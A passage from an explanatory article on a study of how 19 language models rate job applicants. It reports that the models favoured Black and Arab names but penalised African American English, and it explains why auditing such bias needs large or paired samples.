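| A Black instead of a white name | +3.1 | 19 of 19 |
| An Arab instead of a white name | +7.6 | 19 of 19 |
| African American English instead of Standard American English | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |

A test that used only names would suggest that the models favoured minorities. Törnberg suspects that developers overcorrected for name bias because it is the easiest to notice, and overlooked the dialect bias. His results fit that explanation, but he did not examine how developers trained the models. Favouring an applicant for having an Arab name would also be unfair if the biographies were otherwise identical.

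Even when a test uses names, asking only about hiring misses other differences. The models rated people with Black names an average of 6 points lower on self-discipline, and 18 of the 19 models rated them lower. An employer that used such ratings to choose whom to interview could disadvantage Black applicants even though the model rated them more hireable.

The dialect result has limits too. The introductions were written for the experiment and used more dialect features than most people would in a formal application. The measured penalty could therefore be larger than the penalty in practice, although dialect may appear more often in chat messages and interview transcripts. Some employers would also argue that a job in customer correspondence requires standard English. That could justify rating the text lower for that job, but hardly rating the writer as less intelligent, which 16 of the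 19 models also did.

An employer is unlikely to notice the smaller differences by checking a few results. If it compares 100 texts from each of two groups and the model approves about half of them, the difference has a standard error of 7 points, so the employer couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 3 points from chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 5,000 texts per group. The employer usually needs far fewer if it uses pairs of texts that differ in only one respect, because most other differences between applicants cancel out. It still has to choose what to vary, and Törnberg's results show that the measured difference depends heavily on whether it varies names or dialect.
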